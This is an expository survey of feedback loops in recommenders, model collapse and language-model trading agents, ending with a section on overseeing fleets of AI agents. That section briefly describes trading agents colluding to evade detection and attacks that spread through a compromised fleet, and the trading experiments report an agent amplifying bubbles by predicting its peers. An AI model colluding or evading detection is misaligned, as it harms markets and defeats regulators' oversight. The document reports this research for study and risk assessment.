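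The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so large differences between them had to come from participants influencing each other. The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who saw no counts.

They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who could see the download counts got a list with the most downloaded songs at the top, much as a simple recommender would arrange them. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently, and a song's success was harder to predict. Both effects were stronger with the sorted list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

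Quality mattered more than in the urn model, probably because people could listen to a song before they downloaded it. The sorted list made the download counts more noticeable and also put popular songs where people would see them first, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people can share their opinions and are exposed to marketing and critics.

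### Retraining on the system's own results

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated what happens when personalised recommenders train on choices they have influenced. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes. In every round, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item she hadn't used before. Her choice depended on how much she expected to like each item and how high the system had ranked it. An item in tenth place got about 16% of the weight it would have had in first place.

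The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had used by the number that either had used. If each has used 20 items and they have 10 in common, the overlap is 10/30, or a third. An ideal recommender with complete information about everyone's tastes would also produce some overlap, because people with similar tastes should like similar things.

When the systems trained only once, the overlap between similar users rose slightly above this ideal level and then returned to it. The overlap kept growing past that level when the systems retrained every round, but users did not enjoy their choices more. This happened with all four common types of recommender in the study, including one that just promoted popular items, but not with random recommendations.

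So a recommender can make people's behaviour more alike without changing their tastes. The simulation can't show how large the effect is on a real service, because it assumes how strongly rankings influence people and makes every user pick something each round, even a bored user who would otherwise leave. Users who enjoyed their choices least also tended to overlap most with others, but that may be because the system predicted unusual tastes poorly.

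Chaney and colleagues also did a preliminary test of a remedy, reweighting the data to allow for the system's influence. This made users less alike and increased their enjoyment. To see why it can help, suppose a service shows song A 900 times and gets 90 plays, and shows song B 100 times and gets 15. A has six times as many plays, but users play B 15% of the times it is shown and A only 10%.

### Giving new items a chance

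Reweighting can't help a song that the service has never shown. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) tested a workaround on a website of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw the jokes ranked strictly by popularity. For the other group, new jokes started just below 20th place. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group.

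*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger test on a short-video platform that serves billions of people. The researchers reserved some recommendation slots for new or little-seen videos. If they had divided only the users into two groups, as a normal test does, a video that one group made popular would have spread to the other. They therefore divided the videos as well, and each group of users saw only the videos assigned to it.

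Over three months, the reserved slots raised the number of successful videos by about 50%. The researchers counted only responses that came after a video's extra exposure ended, and the increase was similar whether they defined success as 10,000 positive responses or 10 million. This is good evidence that a system trained on its own past recommendations overlooks a lot of material that people would respond to. It is weaker evidence about quality, because some of these videos may have succeeded through a lucky start, as songs do in the urn.

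### Creators who predict the recommender

Creators also respond to recommenders. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. The system predicts what listeners will play, while creators, often using analytics software, predict what the system will promote and what other creators will make.

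Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, model this as a game in which creators compete for exposure. The system gives each track a score for each listener, and the chance that it shows her a track is proportional to

e^(score/τ).

The temperature τ (tau) sets how widely the system spreads exposure. When τ is close to zero, a listener sees only the track with the highest score, but as τ grows large, every track comes to have a similar chance of being shown.

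Suppose half of all listeners want jazz and half want metal. A pure jazz track scores 1 with jazz fans and 0 with metal fans, while a crossover track scores 0.71 with both. Four creators all make crossover tracks, so each gets 25% of the exposure. One of them then considers switching to pure jazz.

| Temperature (τ) | Her share of jazz fans | Her share of metal fans | Her total share |
|---|---|---|---|
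| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 0% | 43% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Specialising doubles her exposure when τ is close to zero but reduces it when τ is 1. Hron and colleagues prove that when τ is high enough, creators can gain almost nothing by moving away from content with broad, average appeal. When τ is low, creators may find niches, or they may never settle because each keeps adjusting to the others. In the researchers' simulations of creators competing for real film and music audiences, the creators clustered together when τ was 1.

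This result may not count against the remedy that worked for Su and colleagues, although a high τ can also come from a system deliberately trying out less certain recommendations. Raising τ spreads exposure over everything, including tracks a listener probably won't like, whereas Su and colleagues reserved particular slots for new videos and filled them with ones that resembled what each user had watched before. Creators whose videos received this treatment went on to make more successful ones. Hron and colleagues' model also assumes that creators know exactly how the system works and are equally good at making everything.

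Jagadeesan and colleagues study the cost of making content. In a simple case, two listeners have completely different tastes. Content that fully satisfies one of them costs 1 to make, and content that fully satisfies both costs 2^(β/2), where β measures how steeply costs rise with quality. If β is 2, satisfying both costs 2, the same as making something separate for each. If β is 4, it costs 4. In this case, creators all make the same genre when β is 2 or less and specialise when it is higher. Competition within a single genre removes all profit, but specialists face fewer direct rivals and can keep some.

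### Machine-made songs with machine listeners

Some of the plays that recommenders learn from don't come from people. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the music service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If AI-generated tracks make up 2% of streams and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, people choosing to play such tracks account for 0.3% of all streams.

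The usual aim of this kind of fraud is to collect royalties, but fake plays can also mislead a recommender. Suppose two songs have 100 genuine plays each, and a program plays one of them another 100 times. That song now has two-thirds of the plays. A recommender that suggests songs in proportion to their play counts, as in the urn, will on average keep sending it two-thirds of listeners even after the program stops.

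Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams that it identifies as fraudulent, and it doesn't recommend tracks that it detects as AI-generated. It removed more than 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. This keeps them out of the feedback loop between recommendations and listening, but it also makes their small share of streams a poor guide to how popular they would be if Deezer recommended them.

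Listeners can't easily do this filtering themselves. In a test that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data suggest that 57% of people have some. All of these figures come from Deezer, which sells its detection technology and so has an interest in the problem looking serious.

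### What engagement ranking changes

Even genuine clicks and plays can be a poor measure of what people want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm, which promoted tweets it predicted users would engage with, for example by replying or retweeting. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets, shuffled together.

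| What users reported | Effect of the algorithm, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| How they felt about the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, the algorithm chose tweets that users liked slightly more than the most recent ones. It did worse on politics, where it promoted tweets that people engaged with but said they didn't want. Ranking by users' stated preferences instead would have reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per user to rank, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might avoid this.

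In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 US users of the same platform, now called X. They also found a mismatch between the feed and what users say they value, and they attribute it to tensions in what people engage with.

Experiments have found less evidence of effects on beliefs. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the Facebook and Instagram algorithms by Guess and others, which found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side over periods of up to three months. They also cite research which found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other websites, although many people had suspected YouTube of leading them there.

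These results are good evidence against large, rapid effects on individual users' attitudes, but they are less informative about the loop as a whole. If researchers change the feed for only some users, creators still make posts for an audience that mostly sees the old feed, so the experiment misses any effect the algorithm has on what creators produce. Su and colleagues avoided a similar problem by dividing the videos as well as the users.

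There is good evidence that these systems change what people see, which items become popular and whether new material finds an audience, but only weak evidence that they change political beliefs. None of these studies shows that the loop changes people's underlying tastes. Chaney and colleagues assumed that tastes were fixed, and Music Lab let each person take part only once.

### Models trained on the output of models

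The same loop can occur in text and images if developers train AI models on material that earlier models produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output has very little variety. Suppose one song in 1,000 is a sea shanty. A random sample of 1,000 songs will contain no shanties about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on such a sample will have no shanties to learn from.

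A normal distribution, or bell curve, gives a simple formula for the loss. Draw n numbers from the curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means using the average and variance of those n numbers. Then draw the next n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The numbers are always slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance is slightly too small:

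expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

If n is 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and about 37% is left after 100 rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero even if every round uses the standard statistical correction for this bias. The corrected variance stays constant on average only because it grows very large in a few runs while shrinking in most. The same happens to any quantity that repeatedly rises or falls by 50% with equal probability. Its average never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5, or 75% of where it began.

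If the service discarded old plays, one of the two songs in the urn would eventually get every play. Suppose it makes each batch of 100 recommendations using only the plays from the previous batch. The chance that two listeners get different songs starts at 50% and shrinks by an average of 1% of its current value each round, to about 18% after 100 rounds. If the service keeps all past plays, that chance never falls below a third on average. If it also starts with 50 genuine plays of each song instead of one, the average stays above 49%.

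In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing old training data with adding new data to it, which is what AI developers usually do. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, with each model writing stories for the next. Errors grew when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the original data more than the value of human writing.

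Keeping everything also worked for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. It only partly worked for a model that generates faces, where errors still grew slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that, in a simple linear model, errors stay bounded when new data are added to the old. The error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the training set grows just as fast but contains only machine-made data, the error added is proportional to 1/i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so the errors keep growing, though slowly. More data is therefore not enough without the original data. Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment with a language model is consistent with this, since performance fell only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

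Bounded errors can still be harmful. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that even 0.1% of machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that repeated training remains stable if the ratio of human to machine-made data is above a threshold, and the survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise treats a high enough share of real data as critical.

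Most of this research considers one model learning from its own output, but AI companies also train models on other models' output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) shows that collapse then depends on which models learn from which. Suppose model A trains on fresh human writing and on model B's output, while B trains only on its own. B drifts because it gets no human writing, and A collapses too because it keeps learning from B. If B also learns from A, human writing reaches it indirectly and the errors of both models stay under control. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of related statistical methods, and they assume that all the models are learning the same thing.

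## Language-model agents: do they follow each other or the evidence?

An agent built on a language model can read a company's accounts, study what other traders are doing, or both before it trades. Unlike a Q-learning program, it doesn't have to learn by trial and error that prices sometimes form bubbles, because its training text describes many bubbles and people who profited from them. Economists have therefore repeated classic experiments on crowd behaviour with language models in place of people. Almost all the evidence comes from these experiments, because few firms let such agents trade on their own.

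### How far firms have deployed them

Some of the best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents, and 80% of them had deployed agents.

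| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades or planned to in the coming year. The firms reported their own use, and the regulators caution that the results cover only those that took part.

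Other reports also describe limits on AI's autonomy in trading. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), cites a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and clients value human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but the survey figures support their view.

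Conventional trading programs have placed orders without human approval for decades, but most firms have not let a language model decide what to buy or sell.

A model that only gives advice can still move prices if enough people follow its advice. If 40 fund managers ask the same model about a company and then sell its shares, the price will fall much as it would if 40 agents had sold. Private investors use these models too. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group report in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. So whether language models tend to follow the crowd matters even while people make the final decisions.

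### An experiment first run on finance professionals

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this by repeating a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, whose traders were 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. A computer acts as the dealer and sets the price at the asset's expected value given the earlier trades.

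Before each turn, the traders state what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. This shows whether the signal affects their decision. When most of the others have been buying, a trader who would buy either way is following the herd, and one who would sell either way is trading against it.

In the first version of the experiment, traders have nothing to gain by following the herd, because the price already reflects everything the earlier trades reveal. After two purchases, the price is 84. A trader with a bad signal should value the asset at 70 and sell, while a trader with a good signal should value it at 93 and buy.

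Hansen and Lee used four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | About 20% | 0% to 9% |

The gap in the first version widens if the count includes traders who acted on one signal and did nothing on the other. The totals are then 65% for people and 90% for the models.

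Part of this apparent independence came from ignoring useful evidence. When the models disregarded their signal in the first version, they always traded against the crowd, which is never profitable either. For example, one agent bought at a price of 15.52 after a bad signal, reasoning that a 30% chance of getting 100 is worth 30. That calculation left out the information from earlier traders, whose sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. With that information included, the asset was worth about 7. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four models, to review all the agents' explanations, and it classified nearly two-thirds of them as using only the agent's own signal.

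The labels on the signals mattered too. In the original experiment the good signal was white and the bad one was blue. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, although the instructions explained the colours. The change did not affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An investor running many copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have caught the mistake by comparing their decisions, because every copy would have made it.

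### When following the herd is rational

In the second version, the dealer thinks there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. Most trades would then be random, so the dealer barely changes the price after each one. But a trader who receives a signal knows that the value has changed, and that the earlier traders probably had signals too.

After one purchase, the price is 54. A trader with a bad signal values the asset at 49, so she should sell. After two purchases, the price is only 58, but she values the asset at 69 because the two earlier traders probably had good signals, which together outweigh her bad one. She should buy despite her own signal.

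Her purchase is sensible, but later traders learn nothing from it because she would have bought with either signal. If the asset is worth 0, there is about a 9% chance that the first two traders both get misleading signals and buy. Later traders can then follow them into the same mistake, even though each reasons correctly. The dealer keeps raising the price slowly, so private signals would eventually matter again.

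Herding was the most profitable choice in a little over a third of the models' decisions in this version, but the models never herded. Hansen and Lee count a decision as "rational" when the trader follows the private signal, so their 97% figure includes many decisions that earned less than herding would have.

They then told the models in the prompt when herding was optimal. The models now herded in 47% of decisions. Herding was optimal in 82% of these decisions, presumably because agents that herd create longer runs of purchases or sales for others to follow. The average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency.

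To change in this way, the models had to learn when other people's trades were worth following. Asking them to seek profit was not enough. In other runs, Hansen and Lee told the models to act as professional traders trained to maximise profits, or as automated advisers programmed to use all available information, and the models behaved much as before. Making a lira worth nothing, or a million pounds, also made little difference.

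Outside the laboratory, nobody can tell a model exactly when to follow the crowd, because nobody knows how informed the other traders are. But a fourfold difference in payoff would give trading firms a strong reason to train their agents to judge when to follow. Models that firms have adapted for trading may therefore lack the independence that Hansen and Lee observed in ordinary models.

### Markets in which people form bubbles

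Other experiments let language models set the price themselves. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a market in which human traders often produce bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Cash earns 5% interest a round, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 rounds, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14.

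In Henning and colleagues' 19 markets with human traders, the average price typically differed from the share's value of 14 by about 21. In markets made up of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the typical difference was less than 1. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are poor stand-ins for human traders. However, three of their six models, Grok-2, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large, produced prices that resembled human bubbles more than rational pricing, though the bubbles were much smaller. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14.

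In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran nearly the same market for 20 rounds with 14 models and emphasised how human the results looked. Averaged across all the models, the price rose above 14 and then fell back. The agents also expected recent price changes to continue. If the price had just risen by an extra 10%, they forecast about 6 percentage points more growth over the next ten rounds, although the value of a share never changed. They traded on these forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do.

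Ouyang and Sui also had the agents write down their plans. When the price was above 14, agents were more likely to describe buying an overpriced share to sell it to someone else. This behaviour worried Keynes, and it suggests that some agents knew what a share was worth and were trying to predict each other anyway. The evidence is only suggestive, because another language model scored the plans, and high prices could have led agents to write such plans instead of the plans leading to high prices.

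Ouyang and Sui also changed the instructions for every agent in a market. Encouraging agents to chase rising prices and ride bubbles made the bubbles larger. Telling them to discount recent trends and focus on the constant fundamental value made the bubbles smaller. The instructions caused these changes, but the results partly reflect the agents' obedience. The second instruction nearly told the agents what the asset was worth, which no one in a real market would know.

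### Forecasts that set the price

Agents in these two markets traded shares, whereas *Can generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) studied agents whose forecasts determine the price. In some of its markets, high forecasts raise the price, as when investors expect a share to go up and buy it. In others, high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers expect high wheat prices, plant more and create a glut. According to Saxena and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell the two kinds of market apart, but the agents' behaviour varied little.

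The same three researchers then worked with Saxena and Fabio Caccioli on a larger study of 15 models. Six agents forecast the price for 50 rounds, and a computer calculates

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

Here 3 is the dividend and 5% is the interest rate. The constant (2.86), gain (0.95) and fundamental value (60) are the same as in Sonnemans and Tuinstra's strong-feedback market. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can calculate that the asset is worth 60, but they don't know the price formula. They earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price.

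Saxena and colleagues first ran a separate market for each model. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. Seven others avoided full bubbles but made biased forecasts. The remaining five, including OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, formed bubbles, and some of these pushed the price close to the limit of 1,000. Groups of people had formed bubbles in five of six markets of this kind.

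| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested on their own | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| Agents in each of those markets | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| How agents affect the price | Trading | Trading | Forecasting |
| Fundamental value | 14 | 14 | 60 |
| Payout at the end | 14 a share | 14 a share | None |
| Results | Two models very close to 14 | From almost no error to large bubbles | Five models formed bubbles |

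### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. In Ouyang and Sui's market, the typical error was about 11 with Llama 3.1 70B but about 0.2 with Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size. Henning and colleagues tested six models, of which two price well in this setting and four do so less reliably.

More capable models don't always produce smaller bubbles. Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it could reason before answering, but not when the researchers switched its reasoning off. They suggest that bubbles need agents of middling ability, which can see that the price is accelerating but not that it shouldn't be. A weak model may not be able to project an accelerating trend, while a strong one may divide 3 by 0.05 and forecast 60.

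The rules of the market also matter. In the two trading experiments, anyone left holding a share at the end gets 14 for it, which gives agents a reason to sell before the last round if the price is much higher. Saxena and colleagues' market has no final payout, and agents earn money only by forecasting the price accurately. An agent that correctly values the asset at 60 when everyone else is forecasting 500 earns nothing for that valuation and can't bet against them.

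Ouyang and Sui's results show that a final payout isn't enough to prevent bubbles. The payout may have been too far off to matter to agents that expected to sell sooner. Agents also couldn't borrow, or sell shares they didn't own, so a few sensible ones could do little to lower the price once they had sold their shares.

Some of the disagreement comes only from how the papers define a bubble. Ouyang and Sui call any price above 14 a bubble, while Saxena and colleagues require the price to stay above five times the fundamental value for at least three rounds. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst performers in Ouyang and Sui's market, with a typical error of about 10, or three-quarters of the share's value. In Saxena and colleagues' market, its price peaked at an average of 58% above the fundamental value, too low to count as a bubble by their definition.

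### What agents do when the others are wrong

An agent that forecasts 60 in a market of its own copies is right partly because the copies forecast 60 too. As in the two-thirds game, a good guess depends on how the other players reason. If the other five agents all kept forecasting 500, a sixth that forecast 60 would earn nothing, because the price would be about 409. Its best forecast would be about 475, because the price would then also be about 475.

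Saxena and colleagues tested this by putting one stronger model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which reliably forms bubbles. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both began by forecasting a price of 60, but switched to following the trend when the price moved away from 60.

| Sixth agent | Its average earnings | Average earnings of the other five | Rounds for the bubble to form | Rounds for the price to halve |
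|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted its forecasts from the fundamental value to the price trend, which slowed the bubble. According to its written explanations, Gemini 3 Flash worked out how the other agents were forecasting, predicted their next forecasts and matched them. It earned more than the others did, and the bubbles became sharper. This is fairly direct evidence that being better at predicting other agents' forecasts can be profitable for an agent and bad for the market, at least when agents cannot profit by correcting the price.

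In another test, each of the six agents ran on a different model. Only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs. The price rose well above 660. It could not have reached that level if the two strongest models had kept forecasting 60, so they must have joined in. Some bubbles formed only after 25 calm rounds, so a calm trial period would not have ruled out later bubbles.

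Mixed markets also gave varied results in the other experiments. One of Henning and colleagues' three mixed markets had a noticeable bubble. When Ouyang and Sui combined two models, the errors usually fell between those of the two models alone, but in some pairings they were about as large as the worse model's. Mixing models therefore doesn't reliably prevent bubbles. It helps if it adds agents that trade based on fundamental value, but those agents may stop doing so when the rest of the market moves away from that value.

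### Beliefs about who will leave first

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, examines a different decision, whether to take money out of an investment fund. An investor who withdraws is paid at today's price, but the fund may have to sell assets at a loss to pay her. The investors who stay bear that loss.

Suppose ten investors each have $100 in a fund, and the fund has to sell $110 of assets for every $100 it pays out. The remaining assets then grow by 5%. If one investor leaves, the other nine end up with about $104 each, so they were right to stay. If five leave, the other five end up with $94.50 each and would have done better to leave too. So even investors who agree on what the assets are worth have to guess what the others will do.

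In the working paper's simulations, Q-learning investors withdrew their money too often. They may have the same learning bias as Dou and colleagues' trading programs. The language models interpreted the game more accurately but differed in their predictions of what other investors would do.

Those differences make a withdrawal hard to predict, but they could also protect the fund. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that shared information will make everyone run at once. Investors with different beliefs are less likely to withdraw on the same day. The protection would weaken if most of them switched to the same model, or if they could watch each other withdraw.

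### From laboratory markets to real ones

The experiments are good at showing what can happen and why. Researchers know the fundamental value exactly, can run the same market many times, and can change one agent or one sentence of the instructions while keeping everything else the same. The experiments have shown that some language models form bubbles without an outside shock, and that a model that prices well when trading with copies of itself can follow the trend when trading alongside different agents.

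The rates are much less likely to carry over. The fundamental value in the bubble experiments can be calculated in one line of arithmetic, while real companies have uncertain earnings and no agreed value. Dividing 3 by 0.05 to get 60 doesn't show that a model would resist a fashionable but mistaken story about a real company. The small and mid-sized models that Ross and colleagues tested did badly when every agent received the same false commentary.

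When Saxena and colleagues asked the models directly, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could identify the experiment from its instructions. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the price formula, which nobody had given it. Recognising the experiment might explain some of the forecasts of 60, though o3 identified it and still formed bubbles. No model could state how high the bubbles had gone in the human markets. Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles were the most like human ones, showed no sign of having seen the experiment before.

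Other differences could make real markets safer. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, no one could profit from knowing the price was too high. Real investors can bet against an overpriced stock by selling borrowed shares, although they may run out of money before the price falls. Real markets also contain people, conventional programs and a steady supply of news. None of the bubble experiments put language models and people in the same market.

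Trials with real money have so far been too small to show much about what would happen if many large investors used similar agents. Saxena and colleagues cite Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest in which six leading models each received $10,000 to trade in real markets. Such a contest can test whether a model makes money, but accounts of that size barely move prices. Regulators could learn more from the records of firms that let agents trade, but only about two firms in the British survey had given agents broad autonomy over anything.

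## Oversight: can a population of agents be tested, watched and stopped?

Firms usually check AI agents one at a time. A bank, for example, tests its own trading agent on past data, limits what it can do and monitors it. These checks can't show how the agent will behave among other firms' agents, because each agent's trades partly depend on the others'.

### Why separate tests don't add up

Suppose ten agents each manage a portfolio. When bad news arrives, each sells £10 million of shares, plus half of whatever the other nine sell on average. A bank that tests one agent while the others are quiet will see it sell £10 million, so ten such tests suggest a total of £100 million. When the agents trade together, the total is £200 million, because each sells £10 million plus half of the £20 million that the others sell on average.

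The £20 million is a *fixed point*, the amount at which each agent's selling is consistent with everyone else's. In their model of a fleet of agents, Nagaraj and Lee prove that there is exactly one fixed point as long as each agent adds less than 100% of its peers' average behaviour to its own.

Replaying past market data doesn't show how trading agents will behave together, because the recorded traders can't react. Suppose the recorded traders sold £4 million each on average, and the agent being tested sells £10 million plus 50% of that average. It would sell £12 million in the test. If it copied 80% instead, it would sell £13.2 million, only slightly more. But if ten such agents traded together and reacted to each other, they would sell £500 million in total at 80%, compared with £200 million at 50%.

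By the same arithmetic, stopping one agent reduces total sales by more than that agent's own sales. If a regulator halts one of the original ten agents, the other nine cut their sales to £18 million each, so the total falls by £38 million.

Ten agents might sell a total of £200 million because they respond to each other's trades, or because a shared flaw makes each of them sell £20 million regardless of what the others do. Nagaraj and Lee argue that researchers need to vary how the agents interact to tell these two cases apart. In a simulation, for example, they could hide the agents' trades from one another. The total would fall to £100 million if the agents had been responding to each other, but stay at £200 million if they shared a flaw.

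Agents can also influence each other through messages. Suppose an attacker takes over one agent in a large fleet. Each compromised agent passes the attack to an average of 0.8 others through shared software and persuades another 0.4 to take the same harmful action. A security team that checks only the software will expect the attack to die out, because 0.8 is below 1. But the two routes together give an average of 1.2, and an attack that doesn't die out early reaches about 31% of the fleet.

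This sum assumes that an agent that has only been persuaded can also pass on the software attack. Nagaraj and Lee point out that if it can't, the attack spreads widely only when one of the two routes exceeds 1 on its own. They suggest labelling each message with its source, preventing one agent's request from carrying another agent's permissions, and limiting which agents can contact each other.

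*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives a broader list of dangers, with three types of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors. The selling example belongs under "destabilising dynamics", and shared flaws under "network effects". A third factor, "selection pressures", can favour agents that do well at others' expense. The other four are unequal information, difficulty in making credible commitments, security weaknesses that arise between agents, and abilities or goals that a group has but none of its members do. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show how likely each problem is.

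### What the authorities have done

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argues that existing rules weren't written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a person oversee every action is unlikely to be realistic. If a firm's agents took a million actions a day and each check took 30 seconds, the firm would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

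Breeden said the Bank's work with other central banks could explore whether markets need new safeguards, such as a switch that limits or stops trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a collapse. It could also explore whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives. In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted such a switch.

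Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised the issue earlier, in a speech on how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability (Hall, 2024, *Monsters in the deep?*). According to Global Trading's summary of the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was again warning about collusion and volatility, and about agents threatening the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

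The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that month, says recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and how they interact. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers there to be limited use of such agents in systemically important functions. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority, and accepts that agents could move deposits and investments dangerously fast even if each one works as intended.

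Much of this is still research or advice. The table separates it from rules that already bind firms.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Halts in all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | In force |
| EU and UK requirements for firms to test trading algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once | In force |
| The Financial Conduct Authority's expectations for agentic AI | Published in November 2026 |
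| The Financial Stability Board's practices for responsible AI adoption | International guidance, put out for consultation in June 2026 |
| A market-wide stop aimed at faulty AI agents | Under study |

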